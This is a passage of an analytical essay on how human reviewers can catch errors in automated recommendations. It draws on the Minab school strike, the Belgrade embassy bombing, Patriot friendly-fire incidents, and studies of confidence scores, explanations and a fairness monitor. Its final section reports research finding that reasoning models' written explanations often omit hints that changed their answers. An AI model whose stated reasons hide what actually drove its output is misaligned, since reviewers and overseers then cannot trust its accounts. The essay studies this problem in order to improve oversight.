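The 2020 account by Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues groups data faults by the stage at which they enter. Faults of *origin* are already present when data arrives. A sample may leave people out, as when a researcher treats Twitter users as the whole population. Records may reflect past prejudice. A comparison of people who made different choices may leave out their reasons. Someone may also feed in bad data on purpose, as internet trolls have done to chatbots.

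*Processing* adds faults when people choose what data to collect, what to drop and how to label the rest. Coders' own assumptions can influence the labels. Analysts who search a large dataset without a clear question will always find patterns, and may base a theory on a coincidence.

*Aggregation* joins data that different people collected at different times and places for different purposes. The people who collected each source decided what to count, and those decisions become hard to see once the sources are combined. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues also warn that, at this stage, people may wrongly believe that the results need no further judgement because the dataset is so large.

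*Post-processing* includes attempts to repair bias by adjusting a system's results. A fair result can be defined in several ways. A correction may reduce accuracy, and its effect can change when the composition of the data changes. Whoever chooses the correction makes a moral choice that the user often doesn't know about.

These faults can accumulate. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues imagine a dataset combined from several others, where one has a skewed sample and historical bias, another is incomplete, and a third is badly labelled. A fairness correction applied to the combined data may have been designed for one of those faults and behave unpredictably with the rest. When one system's output becomes another's input, the second system's users inherit all of these problems.

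Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues hold that people control an action morally when it follows from their own beliefs, purposes and intentions, so that others can ask them to answer for it. A reviewer's beliefs about a case come largely from the machines that supply the information. The researchers argue that if those machines shape the beliefs in ways nobody can detect, the person who approves the action has not really chosen it, and "the resulting operation falls out of morality". Many AI systems are networks of machines that feed each other, and the information they produce is only as reliable as the least reliable machine. The researchers therefore conclude that people must be able to trace the input, the processing and the output at every node of the network.

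Human decisions don't meet this standard either. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues concede that people cannot always identify the beliefs behind a moral decision, let alone the experiences that formed them. A doctor who acts on a blood test has not inspected the laboratory. The doctor's trust is reasonable because somebody inspects the laboratory regularly and the doctor can order another test if the result looks wrong. The argument for traceability is convincing if it means that someone can trace each node and that the reviewer can get an answer when a doubt arises, but it does not show that every reviewer must trace every node.

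The classification also has no separate heading for facts that were true when recorded but later became false. These errors do not come from bias or careless labelling, and checking how the record was first made would not reveal them.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and a pharmacy next to it in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Amnesty International used satellite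 images to date the wall between the school and the base to some time between 2013 and 2016.

The US government has said little publicly. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), he said the Pentagon was "coming to an end" of its investigation. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by late September, so most of what follows comes from people who spoke anonymously about the investigation.

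The main outline was public within two weeks. The New York Times (2026) reported that the investigation's preliminary finding was a US targeting mistake during an attack on the neighbouring base. Centcom officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the military's official target database. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the building was on the US target list. According to most accounts, the military's records described it as a military site, but one of the Post's sources said they identified it as a factory.

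Katrina Manson's June report for Bloomberg (2026), which also appeared in Russian as *Обо всем знали* ("They Knew All About It"), gives the most detailed account of how the error persisted. According to her sources, an intelligence analyst reviewing possible future targets in 2019 noticed that the supposed naval site had become a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official database, and the note never reached commanders. Others examined the site repeatedly in later years without correcting the database entry.

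Manson reports that at least two databases in which analysts comment on images have never been connected to the official one. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends on manual entry. Its planned replacement, MARS, is meant to automate more of the work but is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria was 10 to 20 years out of date.

Coverage of Manson's report credits it to three different outlets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes the findings to the Los Angeles Times, and the Russian translation credits the Wall Street Journal, but the text says Bloomberg did the reporting. A reader who took the three credits as independent confirmation would be counting one article three times. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst noticed the school, years before the strike, and told one person.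 That supports part of the story, although its reporters and Bloomberg's may have spoken to the same people.

### Several dates for one building

The old images that many accounts blame for the strike probably showed a school building that no longer belonged to the base. The New York Times reported that targeting staff used images that nobody had updated for seven years, which, if correct, would date them to about 2019. The school was separate from the base by 2016 at the latest. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes images from that year showing a fence and a separate entrance for the school. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis of the strike, also notes visible signs of a school.

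So the label was older than the imagery. It dated from before the wall went up, and later reviewers seem to have kept it without re-examining it. An entry like this has several dates, including those of the original label, the latest satellite image and the last official review. A recent review date could have made the Minab entry look reliable even though the description was at least ten years out of date. A reviewer most needs to know when someone last used new evidence to confirm what the building was.

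*27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, a blog post, offers a plausible but conjectural explanation of how a building could still be identified as part of a base it no longer belonged to. Its author assumes that the whole compound received one database entry when it was still entirely military, and that planners added separate aim points for the buildings inside, including the future school. A war plan would then have kept the school's old aim point after the compound was divided.

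### What the reviewers knew

The officers who approved the strikes may have known that their information was old. CNN reported that commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of its sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) later reported, in July, that senior leaders had delayed ordering a standard review of the intelligence behind the attack for months.

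This is consistent with the story of the isolated note, since a commander could have seen a general warning about old data without learning that this particular building was a school. But if CNN's sources are right, the reviewers at the checkpoint could see part of the data's lineage and went ahead anyway, so better information alone would not have been enough.

US procedure also includes an optional step, target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. According to The Decoder, Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it carried out the optional vetting. The published accounts also do not establish what was on the screen of the person who approved this target.

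Reuters (2026) reported that the school had a public website, so independent evidence was easy to find. The military's no-strike list of protected places was another possible safeguard. A former official told TribLIVE that staff knew the list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped after the Pentagon cut the office responsible. A Centcom spokesman denied reports that the command had only one person assigned to the mission, but gave no further details.

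### The dispute over AI's part

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and supports targeting decisions. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on the system to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that the system included Anthropic's Claude model and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

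People familiar with the campaign disagree about whether any of this contributed to the deaths in Minab. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame the people who collected intelligence and built the target lists before the war. They say these analysts overlooked subtle changes in satellite images and public information about the school, an error AI would be unlikely to make. Officials who spoke to The New York Times also doubted that new technology was the cause.

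Accounts from September 2026 blame AI more than earlier ones did. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) says Pentagon investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike, along with outdated intelligence and imagery. Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike* lists the same factors, plus a rushed process and deep cuts to civilian-protection teams, but attributes them all to a Bloomberg investigation. It matters considerably whether the military's own investigators blamed AI or journalists drew that conclusion, but these second-hand accounts do not establish which happened.

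The two positions are less opposed than they sound. There is fairly strong evidence that people created the wrong entry and failed to correct it for years, since the wall went up long before the military used AI in this way. But AI may still have made the error less likely to be caught, because a system that can assemble a thousand targets in a day puts old entries in front of commanders much faster than analysts can update them. To judge how much Maven contributed to the mistake, outsiders would need to know whether it selected or prioritised this building and whether it showed how old the entry was, but this information is not in the public record.

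### Changes after the strike

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (September 2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more information from public sources, and staff must follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

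These changes address the failure to look for independent evidence. They do less about warnings that commanders choose to ignore, because a new flag is useful only if somebody has to respond to it. Maven also cannot correct the official database by itself. If it flags a school and nobody changes the official entry, the error will remain in the database, much as it did after the analyst wrote the note in 2019. Anyone who later takes the target from the database could repeat the mistake.

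### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The United States had made a similar mistake long before it used AI to find targets. On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, gave the official explanation to a House committee that July.

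The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. CIA staff had its street address but not its exact position, so they estimated the position from house numbers on nearby streets. This method was far too crude for a bombing and led them to the wrong building. The military then checked the target against its databases, but these still listed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996, so the check found no conflict. An intelligence officer doubted that the building was the procurement headquarters and told colleagues, but the strike went ahead. China rejected the explanation, and some press reports have claimed that the attack was deliberate.

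On the official account, the planners of the Belgrade strike had a correct description of their target but attached it to the wrong place. This was nearly the reverse of the error in Minab, where the place was right but the description of what stood there was outdated. Precise weapons could not help in either case. In both, the checks compared records with other records that had the same gap, so agreement among several databases was little better evidence than a single database. Tenet told the committee that nobody had consulted anyone who knew that the building in Belgrade was the embassy.

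### Five questions for a reviewer

A reviewer cannot reconstruct a record's whole history, but could ask a few questions about it. The table applies five such questions to the two strikes, based on Tenet's account for Belgrade and largely anonymous accounts for Minab.

| Question | Minab | Belgrade |
|---|---|---|
| **Source:** who established the key fact, and how? | The DIA supplied the data. The agency's name alone would have given no cause for doubt. | The CIA estimated the location from house numbers. Asking about the method would have exposed the weakness. |
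| **Date:** when did someone last confirm it from new evidence? | Probably before the school was walled off, by 2016 at the latest. | The target's position was a new estimate. The embassy's address dated from before its 1996 move. |
| **Coverage:** what would these records fail to show? | Changes in civilian use that nobody had entered. | Embassies that had moved. |
| **Independence:** do the confirming sources share an origin? | Repeated reviews left the same entry in place. The school's website was a separate source. | The databases repeated the old address. People who had visited the new embassy were a separate source. |
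| **Objections:** has anyone disputed it, and who answered? | An analyst had, in a tool with no link to the official database. | An officer had, in conversations with colleagues. |

Asking about the data's source would have helped most in Belgrade, and asking about its date would have helped most in Minab. Asking about independence would have helped in both cases, because it prompts the reviewer to look for evidence outside the databases. Somebody had found the problem before each strike, but a reviewer who asked about objections could have learned this only if the objection had been recorded with the target.

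Because it is easy to design a list that catches two known disasters, a fairer test would also count how often the list flags a correct target. Neither case provides that number. Suppose 900 of 1,000 entries are out of date and 10 of those are wrong. Stopping every outdated entry would catch all 10 errors but hold up 890 correct targets. A commander in a hurry will be tempted to switch off such a rule, which is roughly what CNN's sources say happened to the warnings about Iran.

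The 890 delays could still be worthwhile if they prevent the bombing of a school, and a quick second check would keep them short. For a building near homes or a school, the reviewer could require one recent image and one source not derived from the target database. In the case of the invented family, a caseworker could ask when someone last confirmed who lives in the flat, then phone the child's school.

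Some knowledge is out of a reviewer's reach. After relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, US intelligence agencies set out to refresh several thousand outdated targets there, according to Manson, and the critical updates took more than a year. In the war with Iran, US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days. No reviewer could have done equivalent work between receiving a target and approving it.

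### The work of engineers and auditors

Reviewers can realistically ask these questions only if engineers have already put the answers next to the recommendation. When systems merge records, they have to keep the date of the original observation with the value, or a ten-year-old fact will appear to date from yesterday's merge. Engineers also have to make an analyst's objection appear wherever anyone uses the record, and keep it there until a named person resolves it. An expiry date would help too, because a system could then withhold an old entry by default instead of displaying a warning that a busy officer can dismiss.

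Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work. Connected databases will still contain outdated facts if there are too few analysts to look at new images. Some targeting experts suggest having software compare entries with public services such as Google Maps and send discrepancies to a person. That would probably help in a case like Minab, although a map service can also be wrong or out of date.

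Auditors can find faults that are not visible in any single record. They can draw a random sample of entries, compare each with fresh evidence and calculate how often entries of a given age are wrong. They can also check whether two databases that seem to confirm each other took their data from the same source. Such audits achieve little if nobody has to act on them. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in the targeting database system in 2020, six years before the strike.

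Training data needs a different kind of record. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues endorse keeping the original data and documenting every bias removed from it. The best-known format for such documentation is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, which uses they advise against, and who will maintain it.

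There is some evidence that datasheets help engineers notice ethical issues. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd (2021) gave 23 participants a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while using it. The 11 who also received a datasheet consulted it and mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The experiment was small and used a good datasheet written in advance.

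In practice, the documentation is often incomplete. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 percent had descriptions that filled in every section the site recommends, compared with 7.9 percent of datasets with no downloads. The section on considerations for using the data, where a warning about limits or bias belongs, tended to contain the least. An agency that trains a model on its own case files may have no comparable documentation unless it writes its own.

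Neither study measured whether documentation helps a reviewer catch a wrong recommendation, which is different from helping an engineer choose data. A datasheet describes a whole dataset, so a caseworker couldn't use it to discover that this mother's record includes another woman's conviction. Software that logs each change to a value comes closer to exposing such an error, because an engineer can use the log to trace a strange score back to the merge that caused it. But the log covers only changes to the data. If a base becomes a school and nobody enters the change, the log will look complete even though the data is out of date.

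## How the system behaves: knowing when it is likely to be wrong

A system can use accurate, up-to-date records and still make a wrong recommendation because its developers never prepared it for the case. To catch such errors, a reviewer has to predict when the system is likely to fail. This requires knowing its *operating domain*, the range of situations in which developers have trained and tested it and people can rely on it. The reviewer also needs to know what mistakes the system typically makes within that range and how to recognise a case outside it. They do not need to reproduce its computation, which nobody could do by hand for a large model.

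### Two ways to leave the operating domain

Suppose a hospital program warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It reads a patient's age, temperature, heart rate and blood pressure, and its developers tested it only on adults. If staff use it on a newborn, the baby's age is outside the tested range. Software can detect this by comparing each input with the test data, and then refuse to give a score. Unusual combinations of values are harder to detect because each value may be ordinary on its own.

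Suppose that an adult patient takes beta blockers, which slow the heart. An infection that would normally raise the patient's heart rate to 120 raises it only to 85. The program has no field for medication, so it receives the same numbers as it would for a healthier patient. No check on the inputs can reveal the problem. A nurse who knows about the drug can spot the problem only if she also knows that the program doesn't account for medication.

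Engineers can build an alarm for inputs outside the tested range. For changes that the system cannot detect, someone has to tell reviewers beforehand what information the system leaves out, so that they know what to look for. Some of the Douglas County caseworkers wrongly assumed that the risk score included parents' criminal records.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot tracks objects by radar and classifies each as an aircraft or a type of missile. In semi-automatic mode it launches only if the crew authorises it, and in automatic mode it launches unless the crew stops it.

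The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The inquiry found that they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

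The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" query, which a working transponder answers automatically, and received no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircraft's crew did not know about. Patriot already used the lack of a reply as one of the characteristics for identifying missiles, so the check gave its crew almost no independent information, even though it seemed to confirm the classification.

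The inputs looked normal for Patriot's operating domain. Patriot could not distinguish a missile, which has no transponder, from an aircraft whose transponder had failed. According to the inquiry, a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted friend-or-foe mode that all coalition aircraft used.

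Waiting might also have exposed the error, because the inquiry concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed that a missile was heading straight for them, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed the existing rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

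The Army had evidence before the war that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that a series of operational tests had revealed the problem, that software upgrades did not fully correct it, and that the information never reached operator training or battle procedures. Crews still believed the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. According to an Army briefing described in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), Patriot officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

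After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a second check before firing. Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this arrangement failed in April. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system identified as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and instead hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

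The officer either did not know what the order would trigger or forgot it under pressure, and so lacked part of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. Besides knowing about classification errors, the officer needed to predict how the system would respond to the order.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. If all three groups relied on Patriot radars and software, which could make the same mistake, their agreement was much weaker evidence than three independent judgments would have been.

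### Why a rare error can spoil a large share of alarms

Patriot's record also shows why an overall accuracy figure can mislead a reviewer. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days. US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights. But they made only 11 engagements in total, so 18 percent of their engagements hit friendly aircraft.

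The crew facing an alarm needed something closer to the second figure. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a tiny rate of misclassification can make a substantial share of alarms false. The 18 percent is only a rough guide, because it counts launches and leaves out any false alarms that crews rejected.

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's largely automatic design suitable for heavy missile attacks but a poor match for these conditions. Hawley traces part of the mismatch to the origin of the automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told him that its logic was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to fight a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where aircraft and missiles share the sky and ambiguous tracks are far more common.

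A similar mistake occurred on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The crew had identified it as a Houthi anti-ship missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over and did not know that the ship's friend-or-foe system was malfunctioning. Because of the malfunction, returning jets appeared as unknown contacts, although investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified them as friendly. The crew needed to know that the friend-or-foe system was malfunctioning that day, as well as how the ship's systems normally behave.

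### Learning where a system fails

A *mental model* of a system is a person's working idea of how it behaves, including when it fails. Some failures are easier to learn than others. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues asked people to accept or reject a simulated system's recommendations and gave them feedback. Participants did better when the errors followed a simple rule than when the rule was complicated or the system erred in only some of the cases the rule covered. For example, "unreliable in fog" is easier to remember than "sometimes unreliable for older applicants with short credit histories".

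On the job, reviewers often get no feedback on their decisions. A caseworker who closes a report may never hear whether the child was safe, so years of experience may teach them little about the score's errors. An agency can make up for this by having reviewers practise on old cases with known outcomes. The practice cases should include plenty of the system's errors, because a random sample from a fairly accurate system may contain hardly any. The agency would then need to tell reviewers how common errors are in real work, or they might object too often. Reviewers would also need new practice cases after each software update, since an update can remove familiar errors and introduce others.

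The Army's later experience suggests that such training does not reliably prepare crews for new failures. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training much, and Hawley writes that similar incidents still occurred in tests of later software, especially when events departed from the script.

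Reviewers who know the subject can partly make up for not fully understanding the system. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When participants saw a wrong AI label without an explanation, the tutors still went wrong 66 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the crowd workers.

### Confidence scores and answer sets

Designers can have a system estimate how uncertain each output is, so that reviewers don't have to remember where it fails. A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the system is right. For example, 80 percent of outputs with a score of 80 percent should be correct. A calibrated score gives the reviewer an error rate for cases like the present one, which is more useful than an average over all cases.

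A reviewer could apply the earlier rule for deciding when to object to the system's stated confidence. A confidence of 95 percent means an error rate of 5 percent, so the reviewer needs strong evidence to override the recommendation. At 60 percent, if wrongly overriding and wrongly accepting are equally bad, a modest doubt is enough, because the evidence need only be 1.5 times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a correct one.

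Showing reviewers how confident the system is has inconsistent benefits. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict strangers' incomes. Confidence scores helped participants trust the system more when it was more likely to be right, but did not make the final decisions more accurate. A low score is a reason for caution but does not supply the right answer, so a reviewer with no information beyond the system's may not be able to improve on its recommendation. However, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which information about uncertainty improved decisions compared with a prediction alone.

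*Conformal prediction* expresses uncertainty as a set of possible answers. Developers run the system on cases it was not trained on, where the correct answers are known, and record the score it gives each correct answer. They then choose a cut-off that, for example, 90 percent of these scores reach. For a new case, the system displays every answer that reaches the cut-off. The set may contain one diagnosis for an easy case and five for a difficult one. If new cases resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, the set will contain the correct answer at least 90 percent of the time.

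That guarantee is an average over all cases and can hide poor performance on some of them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have common conditions and 100 have rare ones. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95 percent of the first group (855 patients) and 45 percent of the second (45 patients), the overall rate is 90 percent. A doctor who relied on that rate for a patient with a rare condition would be badly mistaken. The guarantee also doesn't hold outside the operating domain, where a reviewer needs it most.

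Some evidence suggests that answer sets improve decisions. In a randomised trial reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), people were more accurate with these sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same guarantee. Sterz and colleagues describe a stricter design, in which a single answer takes effect automatically and the person chooses only when the set contains several. For some tasks, restricting people to the set also improved accuracy. These results concern final accuracy, not the detection rate, because a set of several answers contains no single recommendation to override.

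The stricter design has a drawback for moral decisions. If the right answer is missing from the set, a reviewer who must choose from the set cannot give it, and if the set's only answer is wrong, nobody reviews it. Letting the reviewer reject the whole set would give them an alternative to choosing a wrong answer, but they could also reject good sets.

### What explanations do to reviewers

Unlike a confidence score, an explanation seems to give the reviewer reasons to inspect. If the reasons are bad, the reviewer should notice and reject the recommendation. This goal is usually called *appropriate reliance*, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as being able to tell correct from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. In terms of the error formula, an explanation should raise the detection rate and lower the false override rate.

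Recent experiments mostly find that explanations make people agree with the system more often, whether it is right or wrong. In the 2026 experiment by Marusich and colleagues, 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain amount. Some saw only a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions without measurably changing accuracy. The more persuasive explanations may also have made people slower and worse at telling good predictions from bad, but that finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

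In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of transparency with 240 people who judged used-car prices. The AI based its advice on photographs and technical specifications, and was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw explanations, and some also saw the AI's separate assessments from the photographs and the specifications. The table shows how often participants accepted correct advice and overrode wrong advice.

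| Information shown | Accepted correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall advice only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations led people to accept correct advice more often, and the small fall in the detection rate could be due to chance. Decisions became slightly more accurate, mainly because the AI was right three times out of four, so agreeing with it more often improved accuracy. If the AI were usually wrong about a certain kind of car, the same tendency to agree would make decisions about those cars less accurate.

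The separate assessments did reduce the detection rate when they agreed with each other, with overrides of wrong advice falling from 37.5 to 25 percent. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had arranged the cases so that the AI was equally accurate whether the assessments agreed or not. Participants seem to have treated the assessments as independent, although both came from the same model and could share its errors. Visible disagreement, which might have served as a warning, did not change their decisions.

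Participants in every group were less accurate than the AI would have been alone, at 75 percent. Their accuracy ranged from 62 percent with only the overall advice to 67 percent with both additions. Better explanations reduced the accuracy lost through human review, but not enough to make review worthwhile. However, the participants were members of the public judging car prices, and a professional with access to other records might use the same information better.

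Mishra and colleagues think the extra information did not help because it described how the AI reached its advice and added no evidence about the car. They cite earlier research in which seeing how a model worked made people less likely to notice its large errors, perhaps because they concentrated on the model instead of the case.

This may explain why some additions do help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a language model. Explanations again increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, though this result is based on only three such explanations out of the 12 given for wrong answers.

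A reviewer can use sources to check a claim against material outside the system, and a contradiction proves that at least one statement is false. The fact-checking experiment mentioned earlier fits this pattern, since search results without a verdict improved accuracy. A fluent, consistent explanation with no sources gives the reviewer little to check, even when its conclusion is wrong.

An explanation can also cancel out the advantage of expertise. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors resisted wrong labels better than crowd workers did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the AI gave its reasoning in words. The tutors kept their advantage when the AI only highlighted the relevant passages. An agency should therefore test an explanation on its own reviewers, using cases where the system is wrong, before adding it to their screens.

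### A monitor that compares similar people

Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) propose a *fairness monitor* that tests the system's behaviour directly. It checks for cases in which the system treats similar people very differently, and alerts the reviewer while there is still time to act. It needs no access to the system's inner workings, because it only feeds in data and reads the results.

In one example, a university scores applicants for a doctoral programme using the ranking of their last university, their grades and a test result. An employee rejects applicants below a certain score unless she finds a problem with the scoring. When she opens a file, a monitor creates slightly different versions of the applicant and has the system score each one. It keeps altering the data to find the most suspicious contrast, and occasionally accepts a less promising version so that the search does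 not get stuck. When time runs out, it displays the worst contrast it has found.

To decide what counts as suspicious, the monitor needs a measure of how different two applicants are, a measure of how different their results are, and a rule that sets the largest acceptable gap in results for any given difference between applicants. The fairness score is then

fairness score = allowed gap − actual gap

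A negative fairness score triggers an alert. Suppose the scores of two nearly identical applicants may differ by at most 10 points, but the system gives them 40 and 75. The gap is 35 points, so the fairness score is 10 − 35 = −25. Dividing the fairness score by the allowed gap, which gives −2.5 here, makes alerts comparable across cases.

In the example, the monitor flags three of 4,096 applicants. One of them, Alexa, has a score low enough for rejection. Her invented counterpart, who differs only in having attended the university ranked immediately below hers, gets a much higher score. The employee finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, unlike those at the other university. Another applicant, John, scores far better than a similar counterpart. His grades and test result are poor, so the employee concludes that the system has favoured him and rejects him.

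An alert doesn't decide the case, because there may be a good reason to treat two similar people differently, or the invented person may be someone who could not exist. But it gives the employee a specific contrast to investigate, which she could not have found by reading Alexa's file alone. The method's main advantage over an explanation in words is that it produces new evidence about how the system behaves.

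The monitor needs a measure of how similar two people are for the purpose of the decision. Biewer and colleagues stress that there is no standard measure, and leave the choice for each context as an open problem. That choice is partly a moral decision, because a measure can easily import the unfairness that the monitor is supposed to find. If a measure treats the university ranking as a reliable sign of ability, and the ranking undervalues universities attended by minorities, then two equally able applicants will look very different and the monitor will not flag a large gap in their scores.

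The absence of an alert also proves little, because the search may have missed a worse contrast before time ran out. The method covers only unfairness that the system itself introduces, so it will not detect that an applicant's grades were unfair to begin with. It is designed for systems that always give the same output for the same input. Biewer and colleagues call their example a toy. They had not yet tested the monitor with users, so its effect on the detection rate is unknown.

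### Whether a language model's reasons are its real ones

Language models can explain any recommendation in fluent prose, but Kim and colleagues point out that such an explanation supports the answer without necessarily describing how the model arrived at it. The model produces the explanation the same way it produces any other text, and training that rewards convincing or helpful answers does not ensure that the stated reasons match the computation behind the answer. When the explanation comes after the answer, the model can justify whatever it has already written. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, but may still leave out something that mattered.

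Researchers can measure such omissions by adding a hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and an honest account would include the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to multiple-choice questions, using several kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet included the hint only 25 percent of the time on average, and that of DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Accounts that omitted the hint were also longer on average than those that included it, so a reviewer should not take length as a sign of honesty.

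Both models date from early 2025, so their percentages are a poor guide to current models. The test also deliberately introduced an influence that the models had some reason not to mention. Still, it shows that a detailed and plausible explanation can omit what decided the answer.

A hidden influence on a recommendation matters most to a reviewer when it is morally relevant. For example, a model might recommend refusing a loan and cite the applicant's unstable income. The reviewer can check whether the income is unstable and whether that justifies a refusal. If both are true, the refusal may be sound whatever produced it. But the reviewer cannot infer that the model would have treated another applicant with the same income the same way, because the first applicant's name or address may have affected the recommendation.

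A more direct test is to change only the name or address and run the case again. This follows the fairness monitor's approach, but a language model can give different answers to the same question, so a single changed answer may be due to chance. The tester has to run each version many times and compare how often the model recommends refusal. A loan officer with a queue of applications is unlikely to have time for this. Auditors could test a sample of cases and give the officer a short list of details that changed the recommendation when they should not have.

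## Which values the recommendation contains

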